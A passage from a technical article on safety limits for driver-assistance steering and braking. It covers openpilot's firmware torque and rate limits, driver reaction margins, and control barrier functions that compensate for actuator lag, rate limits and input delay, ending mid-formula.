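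If a message breaks a limit, the firmware blocks it instead of clamping it. Blocking makes sense because the control software already clamps its own commands, so a message outside the limits suggests a fault in that software, and a faulty command may still be wrong after clamping. But the steering then receives no new command, and what it does next depends on the manufacturer's steering unit.

None of this relies on the network, and that independence has become more important as comma.ai has removed hand-written code from the driving side. Older versions turned the network's predicted path into a smooth manoeuvre with model predictive control, which plans a sequence of commands subject to limits. *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, removed the last of this method from steering, including from the training process. *openpilot 0.11*, whose driving policy learned entirely in a simulator that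 is itself a neural network, followed on 17 March 2026, according to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot*.

The firmware is small enough to test thoroughly. According to *opendbc*, the automatic tests cover every supported car variant and must execute every line of the safety code. comma.ai also uses mutation tests, which insert errors into the code to see whether the ordinary tests catch them, and which now take 30 seconds instead of 45 minutes. Because the safety checks compare numbers with thresholds, comma.ai concentrates its tests on values near each threshold. The tests are good evidence that the code enforces the chosen limits, but not that the limits are low enough, which depends on the cars and drivers.

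### Torque limits and angle limits

openpilot steers most cars by requesting a torque from the power steering motor. The 2022 Toyota RAV4 is one of them, and opendbc's *toyota rav4 2022* lists its steering delay as about 0.12 seconds. In comma.ai's 2024 control software for Toyotas, the torque command can't exceed 1,500 units in either direction. With the company's torque-based tuning, the command may grow by 15 units every hundredth of a second, so it takes at least one second to reach the maximum. It may shrink by 25 units per step and return to zero in 0.6 seconds. Toyotas with other tuning may only add 10 units per step. RAV4s of this generation moved to torque control with openpilot 0.11.

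A third limit uses the torque that the motor actually delivers. The command may not exceed this measured torque, $m$, by more than 350 units. For a steering command to one side, the largest permitted value is therefore

$$u_{\max,\text{now}} = \min(1500,\; u_{\text{prev}} + 15,\; m + 350).$$

If the last command was 600 and the motor is delivering only 240, the next command can be at most 590, even though the rate limit alone would allow 615. When the motor responds late, this cap keeps the command from rising too far above what the motor is delivering.

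Other cars accept a steering angle instead of a torque. For the 2023–24 RAV4, the 2024 code let the steering wheel turn away from centre at up to 15 degrees per second when the car was travelling at 5 m/s or slower. This limit fell to 7.5 degrees per second at 25 m/s and above. The wheel could return to centre faster, at up to 13 degrees per second at motorway speeds. comma.ai estimated that at 75 mph the outward limit corresponds to a lateral jerk (the rate at which sideways acceleration changes) of about 2.0 m/s³.

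A limit in degrees per second has a different effect at each speed. If the tyres don't slip, the sideways acceleration from a given wheel angle grows with the square of speed, so it is 25 times as large at 25 m/s as at 5 m/s. The old limits only halved the permitted angle rate over that range, so they allowed about twelve times as much jerk at 25 m/s and were needlessly strict in slow turns.

When comma.ai added Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in 2025, it limited lateral acceleration and lateral jerk directly, with the same maximums at every speed. *openpilot 0.9.9* announced that the 2023 RAV4 and other angle-controlled cars would soon follow, so the degrees-per-second figures above belong to an older scheme. Under the new limits, the largest permitted steering angle shrinks as the car speeds up. These limits correspond more closely to what the driver feels, but converting angle to acceleration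 requires a correct speed and a reasonable model of the car.

### How far the car moves before the driver reacts

comma.ai's current *Safety* document sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control at once, by braking or pressing cancel, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. For the second, comma.ai follows two international standards for driver assistance, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. It calculates that under their limits a car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move one metre sideways. Its 2018 guidance for developers asked for at least one second before a completely wrong steering command moved the car significantly off its path. The driver also had to be able to correct the steering with less than 3 newton metres of extra torque at the wheel.

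Suppose the network suddenly steers a car off a straight road as hard as the limits allow. Sideways acceleration starts at zero and grows at a constant jerk $j$. After $t$ seconds it is $jt$, the sideways speed is $jt^2/2$ and the car has moved

$$y = \frac{j\,t^3}{6}.$$

Once the acceleration reaches its maximum $a$, at time $t_1 = a/j$, it stops growing. From then on,

$$y = \frac{a^3}{6j^2} + \frac{a^2}{2j}(t-t_1) + \frac{a}{2}(t-t_1)^2.$$

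Because the growth is cubic at first, the car barely moves sideways at the start, which gives the driver some time. The later quadratic growth is slower than continued cubic growth would be, but by then the car already has considerable sideways speed.

*Safety* gives the 0.9 seconds without showing the calculation. If the acceleration were at its maximum from the start, moving one metre in that time would take about 2.5 m/s². If it grew from zero at a constant jerk, the jerk would have to be 8.2 m/s³ and the acceleration would end at 7.4 m/s², close to what ordinary tyres can hold on a dry road. The first assumption is more plausible, so the table below uses 2.5 m/s² as the maximum.

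The table uses two values for jerk. The first, 2.0 m/s³, is the estimate for the RAV4 at 75 mph. The second, 4.0 m/s³, is comma.ai's estimate of the worst case, in which the looser low-speed limits apply at 75 mph. Toyota's steering unit should prevent that case because its internal limits are tighter. Both values are below the 0.5 g per second (about 4.9 m/s³) that Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* attributes to a United Nations regulation on steering.

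The steering delay matters mainly at the end of the driver's reaction time. At the beginning, the car hasn't responded to the faulty commands yet, so the driver has nothing to react to. But when the driver brakes, the panda can only block new messages, and the steering may still carry out the pending ones. In the 2024 code, the delay for angle-controlled Toyotas is 0.18 seconds. If all of it is dead time, the faulty steering continues for that long after the driver brakes.

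| Driver's reaction time | Moved at 2.0 m/s³ | With 0.18 s delay | Moved at 4.0 m/s³ | With 0.18 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.33 m | 0.55 m | 0.63 m | 0.98 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.12 m | 1.55 m | 1.80 m | 2.38 m |
| 2.0 s | 2.53 m | 3.19 m | 3.60 m | 4.40 m |

A RAV4 centred in an American motorway lane has about 0.9 metres of space on each side. With a one-second reaction and the lower jerk, the car is still in its lane when the faulty steering stops, but it is moving sideways at about 1.4 m/s. Even if the driver immediately steers back at 3 m/s², the car drifts another 0.3 metres, which uses up nearly all the space. With a jerk of 4.0 m/s³, it ends up almost 1.8 metres off its path. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the car is well into the next lane in every case.

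The one-second requirement is therefore reasonable for a driver who is already watching the road with their hands near the wheel, but it leaves very little margin. A driver who grabs the wheel does somewhat better than the table shows, because they can overpower the motor without waiting for pending commands to finish.

The same calculation is less certain for a torque-controlled car. *commaSteeringControl* (2023) explains that the lateral acceleration a torque produces depends on the car, its speed and the sideways tilt of the road. If full torque produces 2.5 m/s² and takes one second to build up, the car moves 0.42 metres sideways in that second, and a total of 0.58 metres after another 0.12 seconds of delay. A car that responds more strongly to the same torque moves further, even though every message is within the limits.

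comma.ai does measure the delay, but to improve the driving. Since 2025, openpilot has estimated it for each individual car while driving, including processing time, the actuator's delay and the gradual response of the steering. The driving network uses the estimate to steer early enough. In training, the network also practises with varying delays and with wrong estimates of them.

### The cost in sharp curves

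Limits low enough for a driver to correct the car's errors also prevent the car from following some roads. At speed $v$, a car limited to 2.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration needs a curve radius of at least $v^2/2.5$. The minimum is 360 metres at 30 m/s and 90 metres at 15 m/s, so a car taking a motorway exit with a 50-metre radius at 15 m/s would run wide unless the driver helped. comma.ai's *Limitations* lists sharp curves, exits and intersections among the places where openpilot may fail because of its limited steering torque. openpilot also limits deceleration, so the driver has to brake in an emergency.

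A torque limit that is safe for one car can be too low for another. In *Subaru*, a 2024 proposal to change the code, a contributor says the maximum for some Subarus went from 2,047 units to 1,100 and then 1,000, and argues that these cars could no longer manage basic motorway curves. That is one contributor's judgement, but it illustrates the trade-off in setting a limit. More torque gets the car through the curve but also makes a wrong command more dangerous on a straight road.

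Rate limits matter even in gentle driving. In 2026 comma.ai published a standard test that swings the lateral acceleration between 1 m/s² left and 1 m/s² right every two seconds, which requires a peak jerk of about 3.1 m/s³. At 30 mph a Tesla Model Y followed the command closely, but a Kia EV6 could not steer fast enough to keep up.

### The spoofed parking mode

Some hobbyists have tried to get around low torque limits through the car's self-parking feature. Tyres are hard to turn when a car is barely moving, so many power steering units allow more torque at low speed for parking. If a device on the CAN bus reports 5 mph while the car is on a motorway, the steering unit applies parking torque at motorway speed.

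comma.ai tried this with a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip. When its engineers deliberately sent a bad steering command, the one who described the test thought the car was going to flip. The company concluded that in this mode the steering can send a car off the road or roll it over before even an attentive driver can react. It published no measurements of the wheel speed or the car's path, so this remains an anecdote, but the physics makes it credible.

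comma.ai rejects letting the parking mode through and having the panda limit how fast the wheel turns, mainly because the panda would have to rely on the steering angle sensor, whose readings the car reports on the bus. Carmakers didn't design this sensor for safety-critical use. It can glitch or fail in many ways, and an outside developer doesn't know how often, so they can't test the worst case properly. The steering unit could limit the rate without this sensor because it can calculate the rate from how it drives the motor. The panda also falls short of ASIL-D, the highest automotive safety rating, which power steering requires.

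Any check of the measured angle also acts late, because the panda can detect movement only after the wheel starts to move. A motor with enough torque for parking can turn the wheel a long way before the panda detects it. The F-15's first monitor failed for the same reason.

comma.ai therefore uses only the messages that the manufacturer intended for driver assistance, and stays within the range that the original system uses. The steering unit then applies its own limits as well. The firmware's angle limits for cars such as the Tesla still depend on a reported speed, but a wrong reading there doesn't also remove the limits inside the steering unit. This second layer does much of the work, and the panda can't replace it.

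### When doing nothing is unsafe

Blocking a bad message is safe only if the car can do without it. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* states the assumption that, in a level 2 system, "doing nothing is always a safe option". The driver must never rely on the car to take an action or continue one.

This is nearly true on a straight, empty road, but in a curve it depends on how soon the driver takes over. If a car is cornering at an acceleration $a$ and its steering suddenly straightens, it departs from the curve by about $at^2/2$ after time $t$. At 2 m/s², that is one metre after one second and four metres after two. Real steering takes some time to straighten, so the car would depart a little more slowly. Still, a blocked message can have the same effect as a hard steering error in the opposite direction, and no rate limit applies to it because the panda has stopped sending commands.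 comma.ai's 2018 guidance required that a driver have at least one second to take over after a sudden loss of steering in a turn. The torque limit also reduces the departure by keeping openpilot from cornering very hard.

The one-second figure assumes an attentive driver, and openpilot uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. *Limitations* states that the camera can't always detect when a driver is tired or inattentive. In 2026 comma.ai improved openpilot's phone detection and compared phone use on 71 devices before and after the change. Phone use with openpilot engaged fell significantly, but the drop also means that some drivers had been looking at their phones while the car steered.

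A driver also can't easily predict when to be ready. *Evaluating Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* describes tests of another company's system, in which the cars did worst in seemingly simple situations, such as when they had to detect that they were leaving their lane. People are likely to relax in these situations.

Without a driver, the assumption fails completely. A driverless car that blocks a bad command halfway round a bend still has to get round the bend, and one approaching a stationary lorry still has to brake. Its safety system would need a second source of commands that could stop the car in a safe place, and would have to intervene while there was still enough room to stop safely.

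## Slow brakes: a barrier function that accounts for actuator lag

In a vehicle without an attentive driver, the safety filter must start braking early enough given how the vehicle's actual brakes perform. Chen and colleagues studied this problem in simulation with a simple vehicle that moves along a straight line towards a point it must not pass. Its acceleration can be at most 8 m/s² in either direction, and the delivered acceleration approaches the command with a lag of 0.5 seconds.

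If $d$ is the remaining distance, $v$ the speed, $a$ the delivered acceleration, $u$ the command and $\xi$ the lag, the vehicle obeys

$$\dot d = -v,\qquad \dot v = a,\qquad \dot a = \frac{u-a}{\xi}.$$

This is the earlier braking car with the lagged brake, which needs 34.0 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

### How the command drops out of the test

Suppose for a moment that the brakes respond instantly, so that $a = u$. With the earlier barrier function $h = d - v^2/16$, the filter requires $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$, where the gain $\gamma$ sets how fast $h$ may shrink. Chen and colleagues used a gain of 5 per second. Since $\dot h = -v - vu/8$, the requirement for a car moving forward becomes

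$$u \le -8 + \frac{40\,h}{v}.$$

At 20 m/s with 30 metres left, $h$ is 5 and the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At the same speed with 29 metres left, it may not accelerate, and with 27 metres left it must brake at 4 m/s² or more. As $h$ falls to zero, the required braking rises to at most 8 m/s², so the car can always brake as hard as the filter requires.

With the lag, the derivative is $\dot h = -v - va/8$, which no longer contains $u$. For a car coasting at 20 m/s with 28 metres left, $h = 3$, so $\dot h$ must be at least −15 to pass the test. It is −20 whether the network commands full braking or full acceleration, because neither command has changed the delivered acceleration yet. Since the command has no influence on the test, the usual solution of the filter's optimisation leaves the command unchanged.

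If the filter still used the formula for instant brakes, it would start to brake a coasting car at 29 metres, which is 5 metres too late. Even if it commanded full braking at that moment, the car would pass the point at about 8.9 m/s.

### The high-order repair

The command does affect $\dot a$, so it reappears after a second differentiation. A high-order barrier function uses this. The engineer defines

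$$h_e = \dot h + \gamma_e h$$

and applies the filter's condition to $h_e$ instead of $h$. As long as $h_e$ stays non-negative, $h$ can't shrink faster than $\gamma_e h$, so it stays non-negative too. With $\gamma_e$ also set to 5, the condition for a car moving forward is

$$u \le -20 - 1.5a + \frac{20h_e - 0.5a(8+a)}{v}.$$

For a coasting car at the edge of the new safe set, where $a$ and $h_e$ are both zero, this requires braking at 20 m/s², but the brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s². In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the high-order filter kept the vehicle from passing the point, but only by issuing commands beyond the actuator limits.

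Part of that excess comes from the choice of $\gamma_e$. With $\gamma_e = 2$, the inverse of the lag, the −20 in the formula becomes −8 and the term $-1.5a$ disappears. A coasting or braking car then never has to brake harder than 8 m/s². A car accelerating at 4 m/s² may still have to, since the formula requires 9.2 m/s² at 20 m/s on the edge of the set. Better tuning would therefore have much improved the high-order filter in the comparison, at least at high speed.

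No choice of $\gamma_e$ fixes the behaviour near zero speed. In the derivative of $h_e$, the command is multiplied by $-v/4$, so it has no effect when the car is stationary. Suppose the car is stationary at the point while its delivered acceleration is still 4 m/s² forward. Both $h$ and $h_e$ are zero, which counts as safe, but the derivative of $h_e$ is $-a - a^2/8 = -6$ whatever the command. Even with a full braking command, the car would roll about 11 centimetres past the point. Since the set contains states that no command can keep inside it, $h_e$ is not a valid barrier function. At very low but non-zero speeds, dividing by $v$ makes the required braking enormous.

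High-order barriers are also sensitive to measurement noise, because they depend on how fast the measured quantities change. Malik (2026), in *The Space-Time Transform*, argues that for any actuator limit, some bounded measurement disturbance can push the required command past it. The proof allows disturbances of arbitrarily high frequency, which real sensors don't pass on, so the result is a general warning about noise but weak evidence about any particular car. Smoothing the measurements first doesn't fully solve the problem. Malik points out that a smoothed distance trails the true one, so a car can reach the boundary while the smoothed value still shows some room.

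### Shifting the state to remove the lag

Chen and colleagues avoid the second differentiation. They leave the barrier function as it is and change the state at which the filter evaluates it. If $x$ is the ordinary state, here distance and speed, the filter uses

$$\hat x = x + \xi\,\dot x.$$

For the car, this gives a shifted distance $\hat d = d - \xi v$ and a shifted speed $\hat v = v + \xi a$. Differentiating both gives

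$$\dot{\hat d} = -v - \xi a = -\hat v, \qquad \dot{\hat v} = a + \xi\,\frac{u-a}{\xi} = u.$$

These are the equations of a car with instant brakes, since the command changes the shifted speed immediately. Physically, the shifted speed is the speed at which the car would settle if the command dropped to zero and the delivered acceleration faded away.

The same cancellation works for any linear system. If $\dot x = Ax + Bw$, where $w$ is the delivered value and $\dot w = (u-w)/\xi$, then

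$$\dot{\hat x} = Ax + Bw + \xi A\dot x + B(u-w) = A\hat x + Bu.$$

The engineer can therefore take a filter that works for instant brakes and feed it $\hat x$ instead of $x$. The result is a lag-compensating barrier function, which for the car is

$$h_{\text{lc}} = d - \xi v - \frac{(v+\xi a)^2}{16}.$$

While $\hat v$ is positive, the filter allows commands up to $-8 + 40\,h_{\text{lc}}/\hat v$. This bound has the same form as the one for instant brakes, so the filter never requires more than 8 m/s² of braking as long as $h_{\text{lc}}$ is non-negative. The original amplitude limits remain sufficient because the filter compensates for the lag by braking earlier rather than harder. It starts to brake a car coasting at 20 m/s when 39 metres remain, 10 metres earlier than the filter that ignores the lag.

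### How much distance the filter requires

Setting $h_{\text{lc}}$ to zero gives the smallest distance the filter accepts. At 20 m/s, the term $\xi v$ contributes $0.5 \times 20 = 10$ metres, and the rest depends on the delivered acceleration. The last column of the table is the car's stopping distance if it commands full braking immediately.

| Delivered acceleration at 20 m/s | Shifted speed | Distance the filter requires | Shortest stop |
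|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² (speeding up) | 22 m/s | 40.25 m | 39.3 m |
| 0 | 20 m/s | 35 m | 34.0 m |
| −4 m/s² (braking) | 18 m/s | 30.25 m | 29.3 m |

The required distance varies by 10 metres across the rows, although the speed is the same in each. A filter that measures only distance and speed would always have to use the largest required distance.

The filter also requires about one metre more than the shortest stop in each row, because its stop ends with the brakes released. Suppose the coasting car brakes fully from 35 metres. After 2.5 seconds its shifted speed and shifted distance are both zero, while the real car still has almost 2 metres to go at nearly 4 m/s, with its brakes almost fully on. If the command now drops to zero, the brakes release gradually and the car comes to rest at the point, whereas continued full braking would stop it a metre short. For stops that last several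 times longer than the lag, the difference is $4\xi^2$ metres, or half the maximum braking times the square of the lag.

### What the proof assumes

Chen and colleagues prove the result for linear dynamics with a first-order lag of known length and leave nonlinear systems to future work. The proof doesn't cover actuators that overshoot or air resistance that grows with the square of speed.

The filter needs an accurate value for the lag. If the real lag is 0.7 seconds and the filter assumes 0.5, a car coasting at 20 m/s needs about 37.1 metres to stop, but the filter treats 35 metres as safe. Assuming a longer lag is the natural precaution because it increases the required distance, although the proof only covers a lag that is known exactly. The filter also needs the delivered acceleration. At 20 m/s, a reading that is too low by 1 m/s² makes the filter's required distance about 1.3 metres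 too short.

The proof also needs a condition on the shape of the barrier function, because keeping $\hat x$ safe doesn't guarantee that the real state is safe. Rearranging the definition gives $\dot x = (\hat x - x)/\xi$, so the real state follows the shifted one with the same lag as the brakes. At any moment it is a weighted average of its starting value and all the shifted states since then. If the safe set is convex, every average of safe states is safe, so a real state that starts safe stays safe. The proof by Chen and colleagues uses a closely related condition, that $h$ must be concave along the direction in which the state moves. The braking car satisfies it because $-v^2/16$ curves downwards everywhere.

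This condition is harder to satisfy when a robot has to drive around a pillar, because a position to the left of the pillar and one to the right can both be safe while their average is inside the pillar. The shifted state could then pass around the pillar while the real robot cuts the corner.

Finally, the guarantee requires both the real and the shifted state to be safe when the filter takes over. If an engineer switches it on when a car is coasting at 20 m/s with 33 metres left, $h_{\text{lc}}$ is −2 and the guarantee doesn't apply. In this case no filter could stop the car in time, since it needs 34.0 metres.

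### Keeping a car in its lane

In 2026, Chen, Vörös and colleagues applied the method to steering in *Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions*. They simulated a car 1.8 metres wide travelling at a constant 10 m/s in a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, with a steering lag of 0.3 seconds. The state is the rear axle's sideways position $y$ and the angle $\psi$ between the car and the lane. The delivered steering, $e$, is the tangent of the front wheels' angle.

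The whole car has to stay inside the lane. A car that is centred and parallel to the lane has 0.85 metres of room on each side. In effect, the barrier function keeps the sum of the squared sideways offsets of the front and rear ends below $0.85^2$, or about 0.72. This gives a convex set but sacrifices some room, since a car parallel to the lane can be at most 0.60 metres from the centre instead of 0.85.

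With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, the shifted state is

$$\hat y = y + 3\psi, \qquad \hat\psi = \psi + 1.11\,e.$$

Suppose the car is 0.4 metres left of centre and points 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) further left. Its present sum is 0.47, so a filter that ignores the lag classifies it as safe. If the wheels are straight, the sum for the shifted state is 0.80 and the car is outside the compensated safe set. If the wheels already point about 3 degrees back towards the centre, the sum is 0.59 and the car is inside the set.

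A filter designed for instant steering kept the simulated car in the safe set when the steering was instant, but the car left the set when the steering lagged. With the shifted state, the same filter kept the car in the safe set despite the lag and steered it gently back to the centre.

The high-order barrier failed here for the same reason as in the braking example. When the car is centred and parallel to the lane, the command has no effect on the barrier's test, and near this state the required steering can grow without bound. The simulation stopped when this happened. The failure is awkward because the lane-keeping controller tries to hold the car in this state.

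Chen and colleagues also tried a backstepping barrier function. It uses a simple steering rule that would keep the car safe if steering were instant, and subtracts a penalty from $h$ when the delivered steering differs from the rule's output. This also worked, but it left a smaller safe set and produced larger steering angles. The result depends partly on the rule and the penalty, which a designer has to tune. The lag-compensating version adds no parameters beyond the lag.

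The lag-compensated barrier function has been tested only in simulation on a straight lane, and curved roads are left to future work. Earlier work tested the version without lag compensation on a real vehicle. The model ignores tyre slip and lets the front wheels turn up to 90 degrees either way, far more than most cars allow, although the commands in the simulation stayed in a realistic range. Unlike openpilot's firmware, the study does not limit how fast the steering command may change.

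### When the command can only change slowly

The proof for the braking car covers amplitude limits but not rate limits. The compensated filter can require 8 m/s² of braking immediately after a command of zero, and a rate limit would prevent that jump.

As with the basic filter, the rate limit belongs in the same optimisation as the safety condition. If $u_{\text{net}}$ is the network's command and $c = -8 + 40\,h_{\text{lc}}/\hat v$ is the largest command that the barrier allows, the filter looks for the $u$ closest to $u_{\text{net}}$ that satisfies

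$$u \le c, \qquad \max(-8,\;u_{\text{prev}} - rT) \le u \le \min(8,\;u_{\text{prev}} + rT),$$

where $r$ is the rate limit and $T$ the time between commands. A solution exists only if $c$ is at least as large as the lower end of the interval.

With a rate limit of 8 m/s³ and a command every 0.1 seconds, each command can differ from the last by at most 0.8 m/s². The car is coasting at 20 m/s and its last command was zero. At 39 metres, $c$ is zero and the network may continue to coast. One step later the car is at 37 metres and $c$ is −4, but the lowest command within the rate limit is −0.8. The filter now has no valid command, although it had one a step earlier and the car has only coasted since.

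With both the lag and the rate limit, the car needs about 43.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so by 39 metres the filter had already let it pass the last point at which braking could stop it in time. Even if the filter now builds up the brakes as fast as the rate limit allows, the car still passes the stopping point at about 10 m/s.

A lower gain $\gamma$ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gradually. For a car coasting at 20 m/s, the filter first requires braking at $35 + 20/\gamma$ metres, and the required braking then grows at a rate of $8\gamma$:

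| Gain (1/s) | Distance at which braking starts | Initial growth of required braking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 m | 40 m/s³ |
| 2 | 45 m | 16 m/s³ |
| 1 | 55 m | 8 m/s³ |

A gain of 1 would suit this rate limit, but only for a coasting car, and the car would start braking more than 11 metres before it physically has to. If the network is accelerating the car at 4 m/s² when the filter intervenes at 20 m/s, the permitted acceleration falls at about 14 m/s³ and the filter again runs out of valid commands. Tuning the gain therefore helps in the situations the engineer anticipated, but it doesn't prove that the filter will work in others.

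### Building the rate into the filter

*Filtered control barrier functions* limit by design how quickly the command changes. In *Ensuring Safe and Smooth Control in Safety-Critical Systems* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025), the optimisation chooses the input to a small auxiliary system, which smooths it and sends the result to the actuator as the command. The barrier condition includes the auxiliary system, so the filter accounts for the smoothing instead of adding it afterwards.

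Smoothing adds lag, which is easy to estimate for a first-order auxiliary system with time constant $\tau$. If its input and output both stay within ±8 m/s², the output can change at a rate of at most $16/\tau$. To guarantee a limit of 8 m/s³, $\tau$ has to be at least 2 seconds, four times the lag of the brakes. The car then has two lags in a row, so it needs more room.

Liu and colleagues add the auxiliary system to high-order barrier functions to make the command Lipschitz continuous, meaning its rate of change is bounded. The designer still has to show that there is always a command that satisfies both the safety condition and the input limits, and the extra lag makes this harder.

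Another approach treats the last command as part of the state and has the filter set the command's rate of change. The rate limit then becomes an ordinary limit on the filter's output. *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws* (2020) introduced this construction, partly because adding input limits to a standard filter can leave it without a solution.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of barrier function to a simulated racing car. The filter always enforces the actuator's range and rate limits but may relax the safety condition. A solution therefore always exists, but it may not be safe.

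To make such cases rare, they trained a neural network to recognise the states from which the car can still avoid a collision. During training, a state counted as safe only if at least one simulated emergency manoeuvre within the actuator limits avoided a collision. The braking car at 39 metres would therefore count as unsafe, provided that the simulation included the rate limit.

In tests on 200 new obstacle layouts at 4 m/s, the planner was unsafe in 12 without the filter and in none with it, and its success rate was the same. With only 200 runs, the true rate of unsafe runs with the filter could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The safe set is also an estimate, because the network learned it from manoeuvres simulated in a learned model of the car.

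### Testing one command or guaranteeing the next

The finite-step algorithms by Autenrieb and colleagues combine the feasibility test described earlier with an exact search for the valid command closest to the network's. On an aircraft with several control surfaces, they can divide the correction among the surfaces. When one surface reaches its limit, the algorithms leave it there and divide the rest of the correction among the others. Clipping the network's commands before this calculation can make the division worse, even when the result is within the limits.

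The number of steps depends only on the number of actuators, so the amount of computation is predictable. In 2,560 random test problems, the algorithm solved all 1,920 that had a solution and identified the other 640 as unsolvable. A standard solver failed on seven of the solvable problems, all cases where the actuators could barely meet the requirement. In the aircraft simulation described earlier, a valid command existed at all 2,200 time steps, and the filter changed the autopilot's command at 1,088 of them.

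Autenrieb and colleagues suggest the command that does most to satisfy the safety condition as a possible fallback when rounding errors make the result doubtful. But they state that having a valid command at one moment doesn't guarantee having one later. For the braking car, their test would correctly show that coasting is allowed at 39 metres and, a tenth of a second later, that no valid command exists.

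An engineer can get some warning by recording the upper end of the interval minus the lower end. For a system with one actuator, *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) calls this difference the feasibility reserve and shows that a negative value means no valid command exists. In Fikri's simulation of a two-wheeled balancing robot with a torque limit of 1.18 newton metres, the reserve stayed positive under all 16 combinations of modelling errors but fell as low as 0.007 newton metres, or 0.6% of the limit. In the braking-car example, the reserve drops from 0.8 to −3.2 m/s² in a single step, so a warning based on it could come too late.

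Guaranteeing that the filter will always have a valid command requires checking the whole safe set before the system runs. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check for linear systems whose safety limits are straight lines or flat surfaces in the state space. Each limit gives a lower or upper bound on the command, and the actuator adds its own bounds. A linear program checks whether the largest lower bound stays at or below the smallest upper bound throughout the safe set. It can also search for gains that make this true. If the check succeeds, the filter has a valid command at every point in the set, and its commands keep the system inside the set, so a valid command will continue to exist.

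Mousavi and colleagues don't treat the lagged car with a rate limit, but it could fit their method with two changes. First, the engineer would add the last command to the state and use its rate of change as the new input. The system would stay linear, and the amplitude limits would become safety limits on the state. Second, the engineer would replace the curved stopping distance $v^2/16$, which the method doesn't allow, with a linear rule, such as a minimum distance proportional to speed. The car would then keep more distance than necessary at some speeds, and there might still be no gain that satisfies the linear program.

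## Cruise control with dead time: checking the state in which a command will act

When a car has dead time instead of lag, the filter must predict where the car will be when a new command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a filter for adaptive cruise control, in which a car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

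The car starts at 20 m/s, 105 metres behind a vehicle that drives at a steady 14 m/s. Its cruise controller is set to reach 24 m/s, so without a filter the car would eventually hit the vehicle ahead. Its acceleration and braking are limited to 1.96 m/s², a fifth of gravity, and every command takes effect 1.2 seconds after the computer sends it. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, put the delay of ordinary passenger cars at 0.5 to 1 second, so this car is slower to respond than most. The cruise controller is a simple formula, not a neural network, but the filter would treat a network's commands the same way.

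If $d$ is the gap, $v$ the car's speed, $v_L$ the speed of the vehicle ahead and $\tau$ the dead time, the car obeys

$$\dot d = v_L - v, \qquad \dot v = u(t-\tau) - p(v),$$

where $p$ is the small deceleration from air and rolling resistance, about 0.12 m/s² at 20 m/s. The calculations below leave it out.

The state barrier, which describes the safe distance, is

$$h_x = d - 1.8\,v - \frac{(v-v_L)^2}{2\times 1.96} - 3.$$

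The term $1.8\,v$ keeps the car 1.8 seconds behind, which matches the old rule that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. The quadratic term is the distance by which the gap shrinks while the car slows under full braking to the speed of the vehicle ahead. The last term leaves a gap of 3 metres at standstill. At 20 m/s the car needs $36 + 9.2 + 3 = 48.2$ metres, and at 14 m/s it needs 28.2.

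### Predicting the state from the pending commands

The computer knows the present state and has a record of every command it has sent. It can therefore run its model of the car forward over the dead time:

$$x_p(t) = x(t) + \int_0^{\tau} f\big(x(t+s),\, u(t+s-\tau)\big)\,ds,$$

where $f$ is the model and $x_p$ the predicted state. Every command in the integral was sent before time $t$, so the new command plays no part in it.

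Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres behind another car travelling at 14 m/s. The pending commands tell it to hold its speed for 0.6 seconds and then brake at 1 m/s² for 0.6 seconds. The gap shrinks by 3.6 metres in the first 0.6 seconds. In the next 0.6 seconds, the closing speed falls from 6 to 5.4 m/s and the gap shrinks by another 3.4 metres. When the new command takes effect, the car will therefore be travelling at 19.4 m/s with a gap of 53.0 metres. If the car braked first and then held its speed, it would end at the same speed but with a gap of 53.3 metres, so the predictor needs to know the order of the pending commands.

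The predicted state is useful because it has no delay. The equation $\dot x(t) = f(x(t), u(t-\tau))$ holds at every moment, including $\tau$ seconds from now, so

$$\dot x_p(t) = \dot x(t+\tau) = f\big(x(t+\tau),\, u(t)\big) = f\big(x_p(t),\, u(t)\big).$$

The new command changes the predicted state immediately, so an engineer can take a filter designed for a car without dead time and feed it $x_p$ instead of $x$, much as the lag-compensating filter used a shifted state. Molnar and colleagues prove that the real car then stays safe if the prediction is exact.

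Checking the state in which a command will act works for delay between the computer and the plant. Delay can also be part of the plant's own dynamics, as in traffic models that include drivers' reaction times. *Control Barrier Functionals* (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) handles that case with barriers that depend on the plant's recent history.

### The first 1.2 seconds

If a filter keeps the predicted state safe from the moment it is switched on, it keeps the real car safe starting 1.2 seconds later. Until then, the car carries out commands that the filter did not check. Both proofs therefore assume that these pending commands keep the car safe until the first filtered command takes effect.

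For example, suppose an engineer switches on the filter when the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 50 metres. This gap satisfies the barrier, which requires 48.2 metres. But if all the pending commands are to coast, the gap will shrink to 42.8 metres by the time the first new command takes effect, and no filter can prevent that. Before the computer lets the learned controller take over, it has to check the whole predicted path and not just the final state, because the gap could become too small during the 1.2-second delay and recover by the end.

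After this initial check, the assumption continues to hold because each command the filter approves joins a queue that is already safe until that command acts. The new command then extends the safe period slightly.

### A filter that chooses how fast the command changes

The filter in this study is an integral control barrier function, which treats the command $u$ as part of the state and chooses its rate of change, $w = \dot u$. The amplitude limit then defines a safe set like any other. *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws*, which dealt with plants without delay, started from a tracking controller that followed its target well but produced large initial overshoots in the command.

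Kiss and colleagues use the amplitude barrier

$$h_u = 1.96^2 - u^2,$$

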